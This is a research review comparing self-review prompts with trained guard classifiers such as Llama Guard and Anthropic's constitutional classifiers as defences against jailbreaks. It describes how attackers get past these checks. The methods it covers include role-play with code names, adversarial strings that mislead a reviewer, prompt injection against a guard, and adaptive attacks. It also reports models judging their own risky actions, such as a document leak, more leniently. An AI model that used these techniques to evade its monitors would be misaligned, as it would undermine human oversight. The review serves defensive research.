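# Prompted self-review and trained guard classifiers as defences against jailbreaks

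## What is being compared and how it is measured

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Users can often get round that training with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. Some developers therefore add a check beyond the model's own refusals. This can be self-review, in which the model that wrote an answer is prompted to judge it, without further training for the task. It can also be a guard classifier, a model trained specifically to label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless.

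Both kinds of check need a statement of what counts as harmful. A constitution is one such statement, a list of natural-language rules that separates allowed from forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the best-documented guard classifiers, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Both kinds also need red-teaming, in which people attack a system under test conditions to find where it fails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built these classifiers and ran the main tests of them, so much of the evidence on guard classifiers comes from a company reporting on its own product.

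### One disguised request, two designs

Suppose a model refuses a user's direct request for instructions on purifying a restricted chemical. The user then asks again within a role-play, giving every sensitive substance a harmless name. The model continues the role-play and drafts an answer with correct chemistry and none of the dangerous words. Anthropic lists role-play and word substitution among the most successful strategies in a February 2025 public trial of its classifiers.

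Under self-review, the model is given the rules and prompted to check whether its draft breaks them. In same-context review, this happens inside the original conversation. The model can then see what the code names stand for, which it needs to judge the draft, but it can also still see the user's story that led it to write the draft. Fresh-context review uses a new call to the same model, with only the draft and the rules. This removes the story but also the meanings of the code names, so a draft full of innocently named ingredients may pass for a recipe.

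In the other design, a trained classifier monitors the conversation. It may score the user's message before the model begins to answer, or score the answer as it appears and cut it off partway. The disguise causes the same problem for a classifier that sees only the answer as it does for the fresh-context reviewer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness in an earlier Anthropic system. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with the prompt that produced it.

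### Whose weights, what training, what view

The choice between self-review and a trained classifier combines three choices: which model's weights the checker uses, whether it was trained for the task, and what it sees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so two calls to the same weights are two calls to the same model.

Several systems fall between prompted self-review and trained guard classifiers. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose model prompted to label text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as baselines for its trained classifiers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, to label user messages and model responses as safe or unsafe. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the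 guarded model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes as it processes text.

| Check | Whose weights | Trained for the task? | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-context review | The guarded model's | No | The whole conversation |
| Fresh-context review | The guarded model's, in a new call | No | The text to be judged and the rules |
| Prompted classifier | Any general-purpose model's | No | Whatever the developer puts in the prompt |
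| Llama Guard | A separate Llama 2 7B's | Yes | The conversation, with an instruction to judge the user's or the model's messages |
| Constitutional classifier, 2025 pair | Two separate fine-tuned Claude models' | Yes | One sees the prompt, the other the answer alone |
| Constitutional classifier, exchange version | A separate fine-tuned Claude model's | Yes | The answer together with the prompt |
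| Linear probe | A small set of its own, applied to the guarded model's activations | Yes | Internal activations as the model processes prompt and answer |

The properties do not always occur together. Anthropic's first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, so only the fine-tuning separated the guard from the model it checked. In *LLM Self Defense*, an early test of fresh-context review, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge their own answers and each other's; the method did not require the judge to be the model that wrote the answer.

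Sharma and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of training in one comparison. They wrapped the conversation in the same written instructions for their trained input classifier and their simplest prompted baseline, so the wording of the instructions cannot explain a gap between those two. Model size could explain one, because the trained classifiers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the baseline's Sonnet, though that difference should favour the baseline.

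In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a checker's judgement depends on the context it sees. They had models rate code patches and tool-using actions, either in a fresh context or as a follow-up in the conversation where the same model had just produced them. The models often gave more lenient ratings in the follow-up, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve a code patch there that followed a malicious planted instruction. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect; the leniency came from the patch's position in the conversation. None of these tests involved jailbreaks, where a user is actively trying to manipulate the model, so the size of the effect may not be the same there. But same-context and fresh-context review are clearly different checks, even when the same model does both.

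### The measures

Anything that sorts text into harmful and harmless can miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful content, as judged by a stated grading rule. If every attack in a set would have worked on the unguarded model, the rate against the guarded model is one minus the guard's true-positive rate. In practice, the rate depends heavily on the grading rule. Anthropic compares the attacker's results with answers from a helpful-only model, which has no safety training. A grading model checks how much of the detail in the helpful-only answer also appears in the answer the attacker obtained. Sharma and colleagues required half of the helpful-only score in their bounty programme, but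 only a quarter of the topics, including at least two distinct harmful ones, in their automated tests.

The choice of attacks can shift the figure further. With its ordinary safety training and no classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to resist about 14% of a sample of prompts from the bounty programme and 86% of a synthetic set. The model versions and grading rules differed, but the gap is most likely because Sharma and colleagues had removed from the synthetic set every prompt that failed on a helpful-only model. On the bounty sample, even a helpful-only model gave responses graded as harmful only about 16% of the time, probably because attackers had distorted the questions to get them past the classifiers.

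The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If one attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took these numbers from a real case in which researchers reported success rates of 89% for one attack method, which got 392 tries per question, and 31% for another, which got one. They also put 160 questions to a Llama 2 chat model with no jailbreak, 50 times each with the sampling randomness turned up. The model complied at least once for 83% of the questions.

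Graders make mistakes as well. Write $\alpha$ for the true success rate of an attack, and let TPR and FPR be the grader's own true- and false-positive rates (the grader's, not the guard's). The measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The grader undercounts on one system and overcounts on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A difference of that size between two defences can therefore come entirely from grading error.

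Over-refusal means blocking a harmless request. Researchers report it either as a false-positive rate on requests known to be harmless or as added refusals on real traffic. The second figure is closer to what customers experience, but it also includes any added refusals that were justified. In 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, Sharma and colleagues found an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

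Computing overhead is the extra computation that a check adds. Two published figures for it can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. Sharma and colleagues report an overhead of 23.7% relative to running the guarded model alone, while Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest classifier system uses 3.5% of the computation of an earlier classifier system.

### One threshold, two figures

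A trained classifier usually produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. In Llama Guard, for instance, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Take an invented classifier that scores from 0 to 1, and give it 1,000 attacks that would all succeed on the bare model and 10,000 harmless requests:

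| Block at or above | Attacks blocked | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 20% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 5% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 995 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 20% |

Every row shows the same classifier. Its developer could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0.5% or an over-refusal rate of 0.1%, but the classifier does not achieve both at once. A guard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The closest real case is the prototype in Anthropic's first bounty programme, which Sharma and colleagues had tuned for robustness and which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

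The usual remedy is to fix one figure and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in their probe experiments to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and only then compared how many attacks got through. For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues searched over pairs of thresholds, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within preset limits on false positives. The limits were 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns, 5% on single-turn ones, and 5 added points on OR-Bench, a set of requests built to provoke over-refusal. (Choosing thresholds on the same jailbreaks that one then reports on flatters the result somewhat.)

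A reviewer that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but the wording of its prompt can change its error rates just as much. When Phute and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether a text was harmful before showing it the text, it flagged 42% of its own harmless answers. When they put the question after the text, it flagged 9%, and the share of harmful answers it caught rose from 96% to 98%. Both kinds of error fell, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. A poor result for self-review may therefore be due to the particular prompt used. The test was small, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model, and the models date from 2023.

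### Fixed attacks and attackers who keep trying

All the rates so far are measured on a list of attacks compiled before the test. A fixed list is easy to run and repeat, and it allows two checks to be compared on identical inputs. However, it measures only whether a check recognises those particular attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches what the defence under test blocks and revises the attack in response.

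Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than attacks in a static test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model processes for its user. Defences with low attack success rates on static tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A company deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how long it takes to break.

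The most important test of a defence against a persistent attacker is whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all harmful questions in a domain. The success rate per attempt is the wrong measure for this, because an attacker who fails 999 times and then finds such a strategy has a success rate of only 0.1% but has beaten the defence. Some attacks can also succeed without any of them being universal. In the automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a few percent of attacks got through the classifiers, but no single way of transforming the questions got all ten answered.

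A defence can have a low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts and still be broken. Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Within two weeks, it also reported that a participant in its public trial of the technique had found a universal jailbreak. Replaying old attacks on a new system has the same limitation. Sharma and colleagues ran prompts from their bounty programme against an improved classifier and saw even fewer successes, but they warn that nobody had been attacking that version.

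Long red-teaming produces figures such as hours until the first serious break, or serious breaks per thousand queries. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as serious if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Even these figures depend on who does the testing. For one of the team's systems, paid bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

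## How a model reviews itself against written rules

A developer can have the model read the rules before it answers, after it answers in the same conversation, or in a separate call that contains only the finished answer. This choice determines how much of the attacker's text the model sees when it makes its judgement.

### Reminders in the system prompt

A developer can put the rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, and rely on the model to follow them as it writes. This is not strictly a review, because the model never goes back over its answer. Researchers often test it alongside self-review because both depend on the guarded model's existing safety training.

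In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed each user message between two short instructions to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intention. They tested it on 580 attacks, made by combining 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 malicious requests.

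| Model | Attack success, no reminder | Attack success, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreak prompts that had worked on undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. This selection raises ChatGPT's starting figure, so the rows don't allow a fair comparison between models. Within each row, though, the reminder clearly helped, and it did little harm to ChatGPT's performance on a standard set of language tasks.

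Vicuna gained least from the reminder. Its makers had fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama without much attention to safety, and Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder works only on a model that has already learned the relevant values. The same limit probably applies to self-review in general, because a prompt can only draw on judgement the model learned in training.

The attacks that most often survived the reminder gave very detailed instructions for a specific harmful output, or told the model in advance not to give the sort of warning that a reminder tends to produce. The people who posted these prompts wrote them for ChatGPT without the reminder, so they weren't trying to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the reminder could deliberately tell the model not to give such warnings.

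Papers on newer defences still use the 2023 reminder as a baseline, often with little adjustment. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps, whereas most models write one word at a time. Its self-reminder baseline keeps the original wording, which tells the model to be a responsible ChatGPT, although none of the models tested is ChatGPT. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the name "self-reminder" for a different method, in which the model writes feedback on its previous response after each exchange and the system adds that feedback to later prompts. A poor score for "self-reminder" in a recent paper is therefore weak evidence that a carefully written system prompt would do badly.

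### Critique and revision in the same conversation

The practice of having a model criticise its own answer against written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper about training by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They gave a helpful-only model a prompt meant to draw out something harmful. After the model answered, they asked it in the same conversation to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote a critique. They then asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it wrote a revision.

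Each pair of critique and revision requests expressed one principle. The team wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each round, and ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model had generated the rest. The model sometimes produced a critique when it was supposed to produce a revision, so the team added worked examples of both to the context.

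All of this took place during training. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, without the critiques. In a further stage, a model read pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one according to a principle, and the team used those choices to build the reward for reinforcement learning. The finished assistant answered users without a critique step. *Constitutional AI* therefore introduced the procedure but did not test it as a filter on live answers.

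Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques of its own answers were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. When the team skipped the critique and asked only for a rewrite, large models did almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the request to rewrite, and the critique added little. Training can tolerate a bad critique because it is one among several hundred thousand and the revision may still be good. In a live check that blocks or releases an answer based on the critique, a bad critique can lead directly to the wrong decision.

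The first revision removed most of the harmful content. Repeating the loop kept raising the harmlessness score that a separate model gave the answers, but the helpfulness score fell. Adding more principles to the list made no significant difference to harmlessness.

A developer can run the same loop on live traffic by sending the user only the revision. *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (Huang and Nonato de Paula, 2025) reduces the loop to a single prompt, which tells the model to answer the question, rate its answer for harm from 0 to 10, and replace the answer with a refusal if the rating is above 0. In a stricter version, the model writes five answers and refuses if any scores above 0.

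The tests covered seven open models of about 7 billion parameters each. With self-review, every model blocked at least 81% of AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly worded harmful instructions, although some had blocked almost none without it. On 720 prompts that used a mixture of attack techniques, block rates ranged from 37% for Falcon to 97% for Qwen. Asking for five answers usually raised the block rate (Vicuna's went from 77% to 97% on the mixed attacks), but it lowered Zephyr's from 80% to 66%.

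These figures are hard to interpret because Huang and Nonato de Paula measured only the attacks blocked and the extra time taken, and sent no harmless requests. With a threshold of 0 out of 10, a model that rated everything 1 would have achieved a perfect score. The models may also have done little reviewing. A model without a hidden scratchpad can't withdraw an answer once it is written, so a model that opened with the refusal presumably judged the request without drafting an answer. In that case, the prompt worked more like a strict reminder than a review.

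### A verdict from a fresh context

*LLM Self Defense*, the 2023 test of fresh-context review, used a very simple prompt. It consisted of a question about whether the following text contained harmful content, the answer under review, and a request for a yes or a no.

Phute and colleagues needed harmful answers to review, so they altered requests from AdvBench until the models complied. GPT-3.5 complied when they framed requests as hypothetical or fictional, and Llama 2 when they had it continue a sentence that began with an agreement to help. Each model then judged its own answers and the other model's, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers in each set. The question of whether an answer was harmful came either before or after the text.

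| Reviewer | Writer of the answers | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, question last | Harmless answers flagged, question first | Harmless answers flagged, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 was already a capable reviewer in 2023. Llama 2 also caught nearly all the harmful text, but when the question came first, it wrongly flagged answers to ordinary requests, such as how to open a spreadsheet. It still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers when the question came last.

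Phute and colleagues describe the resulting attack success rate as virtually zero. When the question came last, each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The harmful answers were also easy to recognise. Llama 2's output was not consistently harmful, so the team selected explicitly harmful responses by hand, and the test therefore includes few borderline or disguised answers. They also tried to include a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that defeats its refusals, but could not get the published method to work.

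The study's largest omission is that every attack aimed to make the model write something harmful, and none aimed to make the second call, which reviews the text, approve it. The experiment does show that a model can often recognise that a text is harmful even when it has just been tricked into writing it, which is the basic reason to think self-review might work.

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) added strings found by a gradient-based search to 100 harmful requests, and the open model Vicuna complied with 95% of them. With a prompted reviewer in place, the rate fell to nearly zero, whether the reviewer read the request, the answer or both. They concluded that the strings get past a model's refusals without damaging its ability to classify the same material.

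In a control test, Brown and colleagues attached a string of this kind to harmless requests. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna flagged all of these requests as harmful, and GPT-4 flagged 68%. Reviewers that read the request may therefore have been reacting to the gibberish as much as to the content of the request, and an attack in fluent prose would not give them that clue. A reviewer that reads only the answer avoids this problem, since the answer normally doesn't contain the string.

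A yes-or-no question may not be the best way to use what a model has learned. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, point out that safety training teaches a model to withhold harmful text, which is a different task from labelling it. Their method asks the model to repeat its own answer. The model repeats a harmless answer nearly unchanged but tends to refuse to repeat a harmful one, so the system scores how closely the copy matches the original and flags answers that fall below a threshold. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B, the method flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, against 24.8% for the existing approach. Some of the weakness of early self-review therefore came from the question rather than the model. Like the reminder, the method needs a model that already has good safety training.

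### How attacks reach the reviewer

In same-context review, the model receives the critique request while the jailbreak is still in its context, as one of many instructions. The attacker can also prepare for the review by using the original message to tell the model how to answer any later questions about safety.

A separate call does not solve this if the reviewer reads the user's message. Brown and colleagues searched for strings that would defeat both the writer and the reviewer. When Llama 2 reviewed only the incoming request, it missed every attack. Even so, only 27% of the attacks obtained an answer, compared with 45% against Llama 2 with no reviewer. The success rate fell because strings that also had to get past the reviewer were worse at getting an answer from the writer.

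A reviewer that sees only the model's answer, and not the user's message, can still be attacked, because the attacker has some control over the answer. Brown and colleagues had expected that hiding the message might make the reviewer harder to attack. In their next attack, the user's prompt told the model to end its answer with a string chosen to mislead the reviewer. Vicuna wrote harmful answers to 67% of the requests, and when it also acted as the reviewer and saw only the answers, it approved all of them. Llama 2 wrote harmful answers to 23% of the requests, and its reviewer lowered that only to 21%.

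Review worked considerably better when the reviewer saw the user's request along with the answer. The final attack success rate was 21% for Vicuna and 6% for Llama 2, although both had written more harmful answers than before. This is probably because the requests in this test were openly harmful, which gave the reviewer good evidence even when the answer contained a misleading string. A request written in code words would give the reviewer much less evidence.

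Brown and colleagues counted any answer without refusal phrases as harmful, which overstates the attacks' success where the model rambled or gave useless advice. They also say that stronger attacks are possible. The attacker needs a string that works on the reviewer. Self-review makes that string easier to find because the same model writes and reviews, so anyone who can experiment on the writer can also experiment on the reviewer.

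A fresh-context reviewer can also miss harmful answers when nobody is attacking it, even if the answers contain no code names. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* lists fake reviews among the cases that its method missed. A fake product review reads like a real one, and only the request shows that it is fake. The paper suggests checking the user's input as well, but the reviewer would then see the attacker's words again, so no arrangement of the context avoids both problems.

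### The reviewer's blind spots

A second reading helps if the first failure was a lapse, but much less if the model did not recognise the danger, because the reviewer has the same gaps in its knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested self-review on a problem of this kind in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used a benchmark that pairs one harmless-sounding question with two images, one of which makes the question dangerous. Practising a golf swing, for example, is fine on a lawn but hazardous in a crowded office. They tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a recent open model that reads images as well as text.

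| Qwen3-VL-32B | Dangerous scenes handled correctly | Safe scenes handled correctly | Needless refusals on a separate harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 12.8% | 95.3% | 23.7% |
| Reviews its own answer | 16.3% | 95.1% | 11.0% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 38.9% | 78.6% | 22.1% |

Reviewing the answer hardly improved the model's performance on dangerous scenes. If the model missed the hazard when it wrote the answer, it usually missed it again during the review. The reminder helped more there, but it caused many more mistakes on safe scenes. Needless refusals fell in the second row, but a check that can only block answers cannot reduce refusals, so the procedure must have let the model replace its refusals or changed how it answered in some other way. On LLaVA 1.6, a smaller and older model, self-review instead raised needless refusals from 7.3% to 19.0%.

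The blind spot was only partial. Liu and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-32B judge the question and image together before answering, and used its verdict to make refusal words more or less likely. In scenarios where the model has to decide on a physical action, this system handled 31.9% of dangerous scenes correctly, compared with 12.2% without the verdict. The judge normally works with a written caption of the image from a stronger model, so some of the gain may come from the caption. The tests with paired images measure what a reviewer notices when no one is trying to trick the model, so they leave open what it would notice during an attack.

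### Leniency towards its own answers

A model may also know enough to see a fault but penalise it less because of where the text appears. Khullar and colleagues measured this leniency in ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. It appeared in all ten, though not in every task for each model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, whose trained classifiers are the main alternative to self-review.

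In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and the team then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 when the rating came in a follow-up turn and to 0.89 when it came in the same response as the patch. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so a stricter threshold would not fully correct for the leniency.

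In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but rated the same leak 0 when it had just taken the action itself. Shifts towards higher ratings for its own action were five to ten times rarer.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. When Khullar and colleagues placed patches from another source in the conversation as if the model had written them, the measure stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on stored bad answers, as most benchmarks do, could see near-perfect results and then deploy a reviewer that does noticeably worse on what it has just written. The same caution applies to reports of self-review against jailbreaks if they use same-context review and take the harmful answers from a file.

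Fresh-context review avoids most of this, which is the best argument for making a separate call. Phute and colleagues' figures hint that some favouritism might remain, since Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own harmless answers but 38% of GPT-3.5's. However, GPT-3.5 showed no such difference, and its style may simply have been unfamiliar to Llama 2.

### Thinking time and models trained to reason about rules

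Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which may help them judge better when they review. Bai and colleagues found early evidence for this in 2022. They tested models on 438 questions that asked which of two replies was more helpful, honest and harmless. Step-by-step reasoning markedly improved the accuracy of their larger models, and averaging over five separate chains of reasoning improved it slightly more.

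Reasoning also pushed the model's stated probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the model had usually chosen one option by the time it finished reasoning. The probabilities therefore no longer reflected how uncertain the case was. For training, the team got better results by forcing them into the range from 40% to 60%. If a reviewer's scores were similarly extreme, its developer would have few intermediate scores to use in setting a threshold.

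More reasoning does not reliably reduce leniency. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use when rating the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent effect on the gap between its ratings in the two contexts. In some cases the gap shrank with longer reasoning, possibly because the text under review then looked less like something the model had just produced.

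Neither experiment involved a jailbreak, so they provide only indirect evidence about robustness. Extra thinking seems most likely to help when the reviewer has all the information but needs to work something out, such as what code names stand for when the conversation defines them. In same-context review, though, the attacker's argument is part of what the model reads, so a model that reasons for longer could just as easily extend the argument as refute it.

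Prompted review on a reasoning model is also easy to confuse with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about a safety policy. The training examples include reasoning that refers to the policy and applies it to the request. The model learns the rules and learns to consult them, so the developer does not need to put the policy in the prompt. *Constitutional AI* also used written rules to produce training data, but its supervised stage trained the model on revised answers without the reasoning that led to them.

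A developer can change a review prompt in minutes, but changing a policy that the model learned in training may require more training. A model trained this way also reasons before it answers, with the user's message in view, so the finished text gets no independent review. If such a model resists a jailbreak under a review prompt, its training may be the reason, and developers can separate the two effects only by running the same attacks without the prompt.

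## How Llama Guard and other open guard models work

Unlike a prompted reviewer, a guard classifier is trained on the labelling task itself. The best-known open guard model is Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Its weights are open, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Inan and colleagues built it because existing moderation services, such as OpenAI's moderation API and Google's Perspective API, were poorly suited to chatbots. Those services applied fixed policies, did not let developers retrain them, and did not distinguish between assessing a user's request and assessing an assistant's answer.

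### From a conversation to a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model, so it takes a text and continues it. Its input has four parts: an instruction to check either the user's or the assistant's messages, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format of the verdict. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

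The original taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, and adds the code for criminal planning. The same weights handle both checks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

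A language model produces text one token at a time. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability that the guard's first token is "unsafe" can serve as its adjustable score. To get a separate score for each category, a developer can run the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for the current version, tells developers to leave out the assistant's reply when they check a user's message, but says they must include the user's message as context when they check a reply. Checking the user's message can stop an attack before the main model runs, but unlike a check on the reply, it has to judge the request without knowing what the answer would be.

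Since its first version, Llama Guard has checked answers as an exchange classifier, reading the prompt along with the answer. The prompt can reveal what any code names stand for, but it also exposes the guard to the rest of the attacker's text. Inan and colleagues warned that prompt injection might alter or bypass the guard's intended use, since the guard is itself a language model that follows instructions.

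### What the first version learned from

Llama Guard's training data began with conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category.

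The dataset contained 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. A random three-quarters, roughly 10,500 pairs, were used for training and the rest for testing. About half of the prompts were safe. The unsafe ones were spread unevenly across categories, with 3,915 in criminal planning but only 166 in illegal weapons and 89 in self-harm. The published score for self-harm prompts therefore rests on about 22 examples, a quarter of the 89.

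A model trained on one fixed list of categories could memorise which content the red team labelled unsafe and ignore the list. Inan and colleagues discouraged this by shuffling the category numbers and removing categories from copies of the training examples. In some copies, they removed categories that the example did not violate, which left the correct label unchanged. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". The same text could therefore be unsafe under one list and safe under another, so the model had to use the list to get the label right.

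On its own test set, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation API. The curve plots precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) against recall (the true-positive rate) as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of harmful items in the set, here about 0.48 for prompts.

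The comparison favours Llama Guard, because the test items came from the same collection and the same labellers as its training data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that none of the systems had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's API scored 0.588. Llama Guard's drop from 0.945 may come partly from the measure itself, which falls when harmful items are rarer, but its lead over OpenAI's API also shrank from 0.18 to 0.04.

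### Changing the rules in the prompt

Because the taxonomy is part of the prompt, a developer can edit it without retraining the guard. Meta's current default list forbids specialised medical, financial and legal advice, so the developer of a medical assistant would have to delete or rewrite that category. Meta's documentation allows for both. A trained guard therefore still depends partly on its prompt, and badly written categories can worsen its performance, just as a badly written question worsens a self-reviewer's.

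Inan and colleagues tested a change of taxonomy on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy.

| System | Score on OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 |

With a few examples in the prompt, the guard beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own data. However, replacing its categories with OpenAI's added only 0.010 to its score, and the examples added more than twice as much. A guard could also do well on this test without relying much on its list of categories, because most text that breaks one company's rules on violence or sexual content also breaks the other's, as the score of 0.837 with Llama Guard's own list suggests. The guard scored lower when it also had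 to name the right OpenAI category, partly because the two lists group content differently. For example, Llama Guard has a single category for violence and hate, while OpenAI has several.

Further training adapts the guard more thoroughly. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from, on ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match what Llama 2 achieved with all of it, so some of what it had learned about judging harm in its first round of training carried over to another set of rules.

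### Later versions and other makers

Meta built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing guard. Microsoft's catalogue page for the later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes a training set that combines the original English data with human-written and synthetic examples for new categories and languages. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai.

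The newest version in Meta's documentation is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Meta published it on 29 April 2025 and made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger general-purpose model (NVIDIA, 2025). It can judge images and text together, and its default list now has 14 categories, including defamation, election misinformation and weapons of mass destruction. It is instructed to judge only the last message, using the earlier ones as context. Meta optimised it for English and leaves testing in other languages to developers. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta launched a new open family of general-purpose models, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

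Llama Guard's categories cover harmful subjects, and none covers jailbreaking itself. Meta offers a separate, much smaller classifier for jailbreaks, Llama Prompt Guard 2, in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks to detect jailbreak techniques whatever the subject. A developer can run both classifiers, but Prompt Guard may well miss attacks unlike those it was trained on.

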